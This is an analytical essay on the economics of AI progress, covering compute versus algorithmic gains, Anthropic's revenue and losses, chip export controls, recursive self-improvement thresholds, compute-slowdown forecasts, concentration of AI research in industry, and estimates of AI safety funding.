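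When Anthropic's Claude Mythos model did unusually well in the spring of 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be an exceptionally large increase in training compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping the researchers.

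Progress that comes from using AI assistants still depends on spending, since the assistants also run on chips. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth accounting that counts only training compute would attribute any resulting gain to better methods.

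DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual example of progress without much money. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, final training runs made up 12% to 23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek was similar, V3 required $25 million to $45 million of R&D compute. This is several times the reported training cost but far less than the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

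Within months of o1's release, DeepSeek had a model that seemed close to it, built with less training compute. Ho thinks rapid progress in methods makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, which means training on another model's answers. If it did use a rival's answers, the rival paid for part of the result, so DeepSeek's costs don't show that the leaders could have reached the frontier as cheaply.

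A large budget does not guarantee a good return, as Meta's case shows. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about 60% more computing capacity than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. But in Mertens and colleagues' data, Meta's large models were the least efficient among the nine developers with an estimate, and DeepSeek's needed only about a seventh as much compute as Meta's for the same score. These rankings are shaky, because Meta ranks ahead of DeepSeek when small models are included.

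### How far behind should a poorer rival be?

Growth accounting implies that the gap between rich and poor developers should be small even if compute matters a great deal, so a small gap does not prove that money hardly matters, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the company reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, the delay is seven months. To stay only that far behind, the company also has to increase its own compute fivefold every year.

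This applies to Chinese developers, which earn much less than the American leaders. In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Wu and Ho found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue is only a rough guide to training compute, since investors and parent companies also pay for chips. But if the compute ratio were similar, the theory would predict a Chinese lag of seven to ten months. A much shorter lag would suggest better methods, distillation or more compute than the revenue implies. The same reasoning applies to open models, many of which come from developers with smaller budgets.

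### Chip export controls as a test

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It did so mainly for national security, not because investors had gained or lost confidence in a particular company's models, so the controls seem to offer a test that ordinary investment data cannot. If compute drives progress, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind after some delay.

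The US export controls on chips took effect too gradually to be a clean test of how much hardware matters. Nvidia designed the H800, which had slower connections between chips, to comply with the rules, and sold it in China until the US government tightened them a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on those chips, so its success is little evidence of what a developer can do without good hardware. Chinese companies could also use chips they already owned or rent computing time abroad. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so the full effect would have been delayed anyway.

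A small gap would be hard to interpret even if the controls had worked perfectly. Chinese developers can read published American research and learn from the output of American models, so they benefit from part of what US companies spend. A shortage of chips also gives researchers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Compute could therefore matter a great deal even if the gap barely changed.

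A widening gap would also be ambiguous, because Chinese developers have less revenue as well as fewer chips, and a comparison between two countries cannot separate the two effects. Mertens and colleagues predict that developers without access to fast-growing compute will fall behind at the frontier, but they base this on the relation between compute and test scores, not on a study of the controls.

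The controls are also a test of compute rather than investment, because they change how many chips a given sum can buy. An investor wants to know what happens when the sum changes.

Growth accounting also does not show how much progress an extra dollar would produce, because a share such as 59% describes past growth. An extra $10 billion today might pay for a larger training run, or only for failed experiments, higher chip prices or chips that a rival would otherwise have bought. No published study measures how much an extra dollar adds to the whole industry's progress.

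## From capability back to revenue and investment

A better model makes it easier for its developer to raise money, so investment and capability form a loop. A developer buys compute and trains a better model, and customers pay for more work from it. Investors and lenders see sales rising and hope for further growth, so they provide more capital, which the developer spends on compute for the next model.

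Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, they move work between the two when a new release changes which model does a task best. A more capable model can also take on longer tasks, so the same customer buys more tokens. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Better models probably don't explain all of that growth, because some of those customers had only just started using Claude a year earlier.

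### Spending came before sales

Anthropic spent heavily for years before it had much to sell. The table uses revenue and operating losses, in millions of dollars, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Adding the two gives the company's costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 | 592 | $14.44 |
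| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 | 3,366 | $8.72 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 | 12,645 | $2.76 |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 693 | 16,979 | $1.04 |

From 2023 to 2025, sales covered about 30% of costs, and outside capital paid for most of the rest. Excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement from the 2025 costs raises the share only to 33%.

Because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it must have ordered much of its compute for the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. That quarter's compute cost about $5.6 billion, nearly five times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025.

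Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic attributes the rise to buying compute early. Its compute did not change with demand during a quarter, so when demand surged, revenue rose while the compute bill stayed nearly fixed. The increase therefore partly reflects how demand compared with what Anthropic had expected more than a year earlier, and does not show that a chip had become five times as useful.

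Lenders also committed money before the sales arrived. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for this plan, much of it arranged in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion was for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

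Most of these lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed much of the TPU debt, and Google gave conditional support for the rent on the data centres. The largest guaranteed part of the TPU debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The extra 2.75 percentage points partly compensate the unguaranteed lenders for relying on Anthropic, but these lenders are also repaid after the others.

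Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The $63 billion chip deal in October, which Broadcom backed in a similar way, supports that view, but OpenAI's smaller funding round that autumn is a reason for caution.

### Why the order of events proves little

Anthropic had capital before it had revenue, so its early sales cannot explain its early spending. But that order does not prove that the spending caused its later success. Investors who correctly foresaw better models would have paid for data centres before the models appeared, even if the improvement came mainly from ideas that researchers already had.

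Expectations can also hide the effect of capability on investment. If investors are sure that a strong model is coming, they will pay for its success in advance, and the developer's valuation may barely move on the day of release. A before-and-after comparison would then make it look as if capability had no influence on investment. The same comparison would give an even stranger result for Anthropic's share sale in November, which raised more than $100 billion within weeks of the company reporting slower growth and an operating loss. Investors were paying for the revenue they expected in later years, and the weak quarter had changed that expectation much less than it changed the quarterly accounts.

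*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, also says that investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, largely finance developers' budgets across the industry. They would like to know how a developer's cost of raising money responds to a change in capability, but have found no credible estimate.

The expectations may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

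Unplanned delivery delays would make a better test than announcements. If an electrical transformer arrives six months late, a developer loses compute for a reason unrelated to the quality of its models. If its next model then falls short of forecasts made before the delay, the missing compute is a likely cause. With enough such cases, researchers could separate the effect of compute from that of investors' foresight.

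### The third quarter of 2026

According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only 47% between the second and third. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Meanwhile, compute costs rose by about 78%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

The operating loss is weak evidence that the loop is failing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic named its $5 billion of short-notice compute as a main cause. Companies buy compute at short notice when they have ordered too little, which suggests that demand was stronger than Anthropic had expected in 2025. Compute spending also followed demand within months in this case. The quarter's costs also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable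 donations, according to Sacra. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The slower growth is harder to dismiss, because price cuts explain only part of it. They reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. He notes that users disliked several Opus releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation.

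These explanations have different consequences for investment. If customers moved to a rival with a better model, then better models still bring in revenue, and the rival will spend it on compute instead. If most customers already have all the AI they want, a better model will bring in less new revenue no matter who builds it. One company's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but Sacra estimates that the run rate rose only 23% between July and October, from $65 billion to $80 billion.

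### When models do part of the research

Models can also speed up progress without first generating revenue, by helping to develop their successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at this.

Cunningham and his co-authors set out when such a loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed the same. Better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, which produces better methods. New ideas may also become harder to find, which works against the loop. Their condition is

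r × p × k > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage improvement in methods that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1, because they estimate that both have grown about threefold a year.
- p is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- k converts better methods into index points. They estimate it at 6.5, so methods that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points.

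With these values, p has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, improving methods by 1% would add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1% and improve methods by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research over about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of p is about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough.

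The fourfold gain is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would put p at only about 4%. Faster engineers also do not speed up research by the same factor, since their work is only one part of it. However, p is probably rising. The 16-point average includes early models that helped very little, so the latest point may have added more than 9%.

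The threshold is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while research effort grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would meet the condition. If methods improve threefold while research effort grows fivefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Research effort may well be growing faster than Cunningham and his co-authors assumed, given how much more compute OpenAI now uses for internal coding assistants.

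A loop that fails the condition can still matter a great deal. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further improvement of a little under 0.6%, which leads to another, smaller one, and so on. Together, these later gains more than double the effect of any outside boost to research.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model requires two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls by just under half, because the other process costs as much as before. AI may be good at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, and much worse at choosing an architecture, where each test is expensive.

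Some gains in capability might not raise revenue much. An AI system could become excellent at research tasks with clear scores while improving slowly at the messier work that most customers pay for. Its developer would then have better algorithms but little extra income to buy the chips needed to test them.

### Two weak loops can add up

In the paper's fuller model, the strengths of the revenue and research loops are added together, and progress accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1. The paper does not estimate this full condition, but existing figures allow a rough estimate. Leading developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year while Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% for each point. If training budgets grew in line with revenue and better models caused all of the revenue growth, the revenue loop would have a strength of about 0.5. The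 research loop, at 9% a point, has a strength of just under 0.6, so the sum would be slightly above 1.

Both figures are high estimates, because part of the revenue growth comes from customers who would have adopted AI anyway, and engineers probably overestimate how much faster they work. The sum is therefore not evidence that the threshold has been crossed, but it shows that testing only the research loop could miss an acceleration. The two loops also run at different speeds. A developer can give its researchers a new model within days, but turning extra revenue into a working data centre may take two years.

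### When investors lose confidence

The revenue loop can also run in reverse. If investors expect less from AI, developers and hyperscalers find it harder to pay for compute, later models improve more slowly, and revenue falls short. The shortfall would seem to confirm the investors' doubts, even if the lack of funding had caused it.

Some strain was visible in late 2026. By PYMNTS' count, five hyperscalers had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of negative $31.8 billion in the third quarter, so they had to borrow or use up savings. In a survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

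The survey measures the opinions of investors, who do not set the companies' budgets. Their prediction would also come true if only one hyperscaler made a small cut. But their opinions matter more when free cash flow is negative, because a company that cannot pay for its data centres from its operations depends more on investors to lend to it or buy its shares.

A sudden loss of outside funding would hurt some developers more than others. Anthropic's third-quarter sales covered nearly all of its operating costs, so it could continue at about its current size but would struggle to pay for the capacity it has promised to buy. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs. Without new capital, it would eventually have to make very large cuts, and research would be the easiest thing to cut, since reducing service to customers would also reduce revenue.

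A fall in capital spending would not immediately reduce the compute available for new models. Chips already in data centres would keep running, long-term contracts would keep some orders in place, and companies would probably finish most buildings they had started. They could cut chip orders sooner, because chips are about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre and go in near the end.

Better chips would also reduce the effect of a cut in spending. If a dollar continued to buy 49% more performance each year, companies could cut capital spending by about a third in one year and still buy as much new computing power as the year before.

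### How much a slowdown would delay progress

Growth in frontier training compute could slow from fivefold to twofold a year without a cut in spending. Once the leading developers could no longer take chips from other users, their training compute would roughly double each year if capital spending grew 34% a year and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year.

If compute grows by a factor c each year and methods improve by a factor a, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes

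ln 1,000 / (ln c + ln a) years

The answer depends mostly on what happens to methods when compute slows.

| Assumption | Compute per year | Methods per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| Methods improve as fast as before | 2× | 3× | 3.9 |
| Methods slow down partly | 2× | 2× | 4.9 |
| Methods slow down in proportion to compute | 2× | 1.6× | 5.9 |
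| AI doubles the usual pace of methods | 2× | 9× | 2.4 |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the case in which methods slow down in proportion. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve according to this equation:

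dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of methods and E is the compute available for experiments. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of all research and training compute therefore halves the rate of progress in methods and the growth rate of the time horizon.

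One model uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model projects that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At a success rate of 80%, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

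The experimental support is limited. If the model is right, a given percentage increase in training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage at any scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they corrected for models with a poor balance of parameters and data. They also saw some levelling off among the largest models and do not call the evidence decisive. If returns to compute fall like this, delays grow much longer, for example from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

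The study's dates are already outdated. OpenAI has since replaced its spending forecast, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, about twice as fast as doubling every seven months. The useful part of the study is its proportional rule, which assumes that experimental compute is the only limit on research into methods.

Whitfill and colleagues also modelled human researchers' contribution. For OpenAI, they used an estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, and staff numbers that grow 60% a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% rather than 50%. With the same weights and unchanged hiring, progress in methods in the example above would slow from threefold to about twofold a year, which gives the 4.9 years in the table. But a company short of money for chips would probably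 hire fewer people too, which would bring the result closer to 5.9 years.

METR's own paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a more optimistic forecast. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in methods will partly offset the slowdown. It also predicts that AI will do a substantial share of AI research once the horizon reaches tens of hours. AI that can complete month-long tasks would then arrive sooner.

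If AI assistants doubled the pace of improvement in methods, the thousandfold gain would arrive slightly sooner than it would have without a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for missing experiments. METR's finding that Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that AI can already help a great deal. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time, so the finding doesn't show whether AI researchers could keep up the pace with far fewer new chips.

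## Which research the money favours

Money affects which ideas researchers try, an effect the forecasts above leave out because they treat research as a single quantity that speeds up or slows down. Companies first test methods that suit the chips they already have. They also put more effort into tasks that customers pay for, attract researchers from employers with less compute, and keep valuable results to themselves. Each of these behaviours can speed up work on one approach while others get less attention.

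### Ideas that suit the chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which include today's language models. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but deep networks gained wide acceptance only decades later. Ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel, which makes them slow at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

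Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers designed for video games, can do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The lottery now favours neural networks, especially Transformers. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but existing chips perform them at a tenth of the speed. It would take five times as long, and a developer that pays for chips by the hour would drop it. Hooker gives the real example of capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She concedes that nobody can say whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the size of the loss is unknown.

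*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the concern to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Chips built for Transformers could lead companies to neglect diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. The paper acknowledges that the lottery can also speed up progress, because researchers concentrate on what already works.

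*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The main obstacle to building such a chip is uncertain demand rather than money. Development takes two to three years, and a chip pays off only if people will use it for more than three years after that, which nobody can promise for an untested idea. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, based on a 2019 estimate. That is less than 0.3% of the cost of the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt data centre.

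Long hardware leases strengthen the preference for methods that run well on the chips a company already has. Because Anthropic has a five-year lease on TPU equipment, a method that ran badly on TPUs would have to be good enough to justify paying for other chips as well.

### Tasks that customers pay for

Programming is the clearest case of a task that attracts both customers and training effort. AI developers also have reasons besides revenue to work on it, so their attention to programming doesn't prove that revenue alone sets the direction of research. A program can check whether code runs, which suits reinforcement learning, and a model that writes good code speeds up its developer's own research. Advice on treating a chronic illness may be just as valuable to society, but it can take years to find out whether the advice was right.

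Developers rarely disclose how they divide training between tasks, so the best evidence on commercial focus comes from published papers, and it is older. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, collected 1.84 million papers from a large online archive, up to August 2020, and picked out those about AI. A program then sorted the words in their summaries into 557 usable topics. One of the three ways in which Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of these topics was

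diversity = Σ sᵢ × sⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the shares of research on two different topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair twice. Topics are close together if they often appear in the same paper. With three unrelated topics of equal size and a distance of 1 between each pair, diversity is 0.67. If one topic grows to 80% of the field and the others shrink to 10% each, diversity falls to 0.34. If the shares stay equal but two topics are nearly the same, with a distance of 0.1, it falls to 0.47.

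On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning spread to new uses, and then stagnated from 2017. Other ways of choosing the papers and finding the topics gave broadly similar results, though in some cases diversity declined at the end. This is a weaker result than the "narrowing" in the title, since the field was still more diverse in 2020 than before deep learning took off.

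In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than university research on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and making programs run well on GPUs, while academics wrote more about medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, law and ethics.

Companies took part in a small share of the research but had a large influence on it. Papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and the number of institutions involved, company papers still received about twice as many citations as other papers.

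However, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the universities with the narrowest research, which was about as narrow as that of Google and Microsoft. These universities also worked closely with companies, so company influence may have narrowed their research. They may equally have chosen the same topics because those topics were producing results. The study is descriptive and cannot separate the two explanations.

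More recent figures show that other kinds of AI research have survived. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024. Its topic counts imply that about 76% concerned machine learning, 13% generative AI, 8% knowledge-based systems, 7% evolutionary computation and 4% logic and reasoning, with some papers counted under several topics. But a count of papers gives a student's experiment the same weight as a project with a billion dollars of compute, and the field is probably much narrower when measured by spending.

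### Researchers go where the compute is

A researcher whose idea needs a large experiment has a strong reason to join a company that can pay for it. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the resulting shift towards industry in a 2023 paper in *Science*, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. The middle columns below show their figures, which end in 2020 or 2021, and the last column shows figures from Stanford HAI.

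| Measure | Early figure | 2020–21 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who joined industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) | 65% (2024) |
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | – |
| Industry's share of notable AI models | – | – | 92% (2025) |

The two measures of models are not comparable, because Stanford HAI uses a list of "notable" models that Epoch AI selects for their technical advances, historical importance or citations as well as their size. Both show that universities have almost stopped producing leading models on their own. In 2025, companies made 87 of the 95 notable models, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. Ahmed and his co-authors also found that companies, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 AI benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time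 from 2020.

The share of new PhDs joining industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell by 12 percentage points over the next two years. Industry hired about as many in 2024 (288) as in 2022 (280), while university hires rose from 79 to 145. The Stanford HAI report counts this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities, but the evidence is weak because it covers only new graduates, not the experienced researchers whom companies compete for most. Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006.

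University researchers also lack a frontier developer's compute. A group that ran eight modern AI chips for a year, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, less than half of what it took to train Chinchilla in 2022. At $2 an hour per chip, the year would cost about $140,000. A well-funded group can afford that, so universities can still study small models, test ideas cheaply and examine models that others have released, but they cannot check whether their ideas work at the largest scale.

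Public computing centres have struggled to meet academic demand for computing power. Demand for GPUs on Canada's national research network grew 25-fold between 2013 and the early 2020s, and in the later years the network could meet only 20% of it. Access is also unequal among universities. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020) describes a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, which found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012. Among universities, the increase was concentrated in the world's top 50.

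Careful preparation of training data can sometimes make up for a smaller budget. The AI Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. This shows that a smaller organisation can do well within the dominant approach, but since the model is still a Transformer trained on text, it doesn't show that such an organisation can establish a different one.

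### Results that stay inside the company

In the 2010s, large technology companies published much of their AI research and often released the code. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the companies did this because publishing attracted talented staff, the methods were most useful to companies with their own data and computers, and the technology giants mostly operated in neighbouring markets and did not compete directly. The last reason has largely disappeared, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now compete to build the same kind of model.

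Disclosure has fallen as competition has grown. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models and made only four open source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, training data size and training duration of several of their largest models.

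Companies also appear to be producing fewer of the most influential AI papers, with 19 of the 100 most cited in 2022 but only six in 2024. Secrecy could explain the fall, but companies may also be publishing more of their best work with universities, and the count seems to leave out such joint papers. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, more than the six credited to all companies. Citation counts for recent papers can also still change.

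Secrecy makes research more expensive for everyone else. If ten companies each spend $20 million on the same idea and it fails every time, the industry has spent $200 million to learn what it could have learned from one published paper. Secrecy also affects which research outsiders do, because they build on the methods they can see. And it limits what studies of published papers can prove about whether research is narrowing, since a developer may be testing many unusual ideas in private.

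### Money for other approaches

Investors also fund alternatives to the dominant approach. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to build a safe superhuman system without selling other products first. In the year to mid-2025, the company raised about $2 billion. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has also raised large sums for a company that rejects language models as the route to human-level intelligence and works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

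A company with two billion dollars can test a new idea far more thoroughly than a university can, but it cannot match the leaders' spending for long. At Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs, the whole sum would pay for a little under a quarter of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity for one year, leaving nothing for salaries. OpenAI had about eight times that capacity at the end of 2025.

If a small company's idea works on existing chips, the leading companies can catch up as quickly as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, and then train at a larger scale before the small company has built a data centre. The idea could then succeed even if the small company does not. But investors who expect this have less reason to fund the small company, and the company has more reason to keep its results secret.

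Such quick changes also support the argument that concentration is efficient. Companies moved to reasoning models when the evidence favoured them, which shows they will change parts of their methods. While an approach keeps improving at a steady rate, each extra team working on it can use the same chips, software and training data, whereas a team on a different approach has to build its own. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may reflect only inertia, or a lack of the skills or equipment needed to use better methods.

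Reasoning models were an easy change for the companies because they are still Transformers and run on the same chips as earlier models. The companies' willingness to adopt them is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat an idea that needed different hardware.

Companies also have too little incentive to keep developing alternatives. Suppose a second approach costs $1 billion to develop and has a 10% chance of one day being worth $50 billion to the whole industry. The expected benefit is $5 billion, so the industry as a whole should pay for it. But a company that could capture only a tenth of the benefit would expect to get back just $500 million of its $1 billion. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models with this kind of result, in which researchers crowd into the most promising area and neglect others that would be worth more in the long run.

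Governments could pay instead, but their budgets are much smaller. Ahmed and his co-authors report that US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Public funders also tend to prefer whatever looks most promising today, and they know less than researchers about which unusual ideas are good. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentration in a few companies could weaken competition in research.

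The history of neural networks supports both sides. They were once the neglected alternative, and research on them continued for decades with little money and unsuitable computers, so today's minority approaches may survive too. But neural networks took decades to succeed, and did so only because demand for better video games had funded a chip that happened to suit them.

A similar wait would matter more if language models stopped improving or proved too hard to make safe. Klinger and colleagues list weaknesses that deep learning already had in 2020, including unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If an alternative ran on existing chips, companies could move to it quickly, as they did with reasoning models. If it needed a new kind of chip, they would have to spend two to three years developing one and then equip data centres with it, while still paying rent on the old chips. They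 would also need people who understood the alternative, who would have to come from the small groups that had kept working on it.

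## How much is spent on safety work

The leading AI developers do not publish what they spend on safety. Even with access to their accounts, an outsider would have to judge which spending counts as safety. Suppose OpenAI spends $10 million on a training method that makes a model follow instructions more closely. The model becomes both more useful and less likely to do things nobody asked for, so OpenAI could count the money as safety spending, capability spending or half of each. Counting compute instead of dollars does not solve the problem. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

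Totals also depend on which activities count. Most figures in circulation fit one of three definitions:

- narrow: research on severe risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon;
- middle: the same research plus policy work, training for new researchers, and tests of new models for dangerous abilities;
- broad: all of that plus ordinary testing, computer security, blocking misuse and protecting vulnerable users.

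### Donors, governments and developers

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Schmidt Sciences funds mostly academic research. The amounts below are rough estimates of what each gives to AI safety, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
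|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Smaller funders bring the totals to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders give to one another. Most of this money fits the middle definition. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, whose grants are closer to the narrow definition, gave about $140 million in 2025. The Longview forecast simply doubles the figure for the first half of 2026.

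The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest to classify. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and the $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of that will go to what it calls AI resilience. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), that programme covers model safety, young users, and both natural and AI-enabled biological threats, so it fits only the broad definition. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion to health and resilience together, without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including about $2 million for AI safety.

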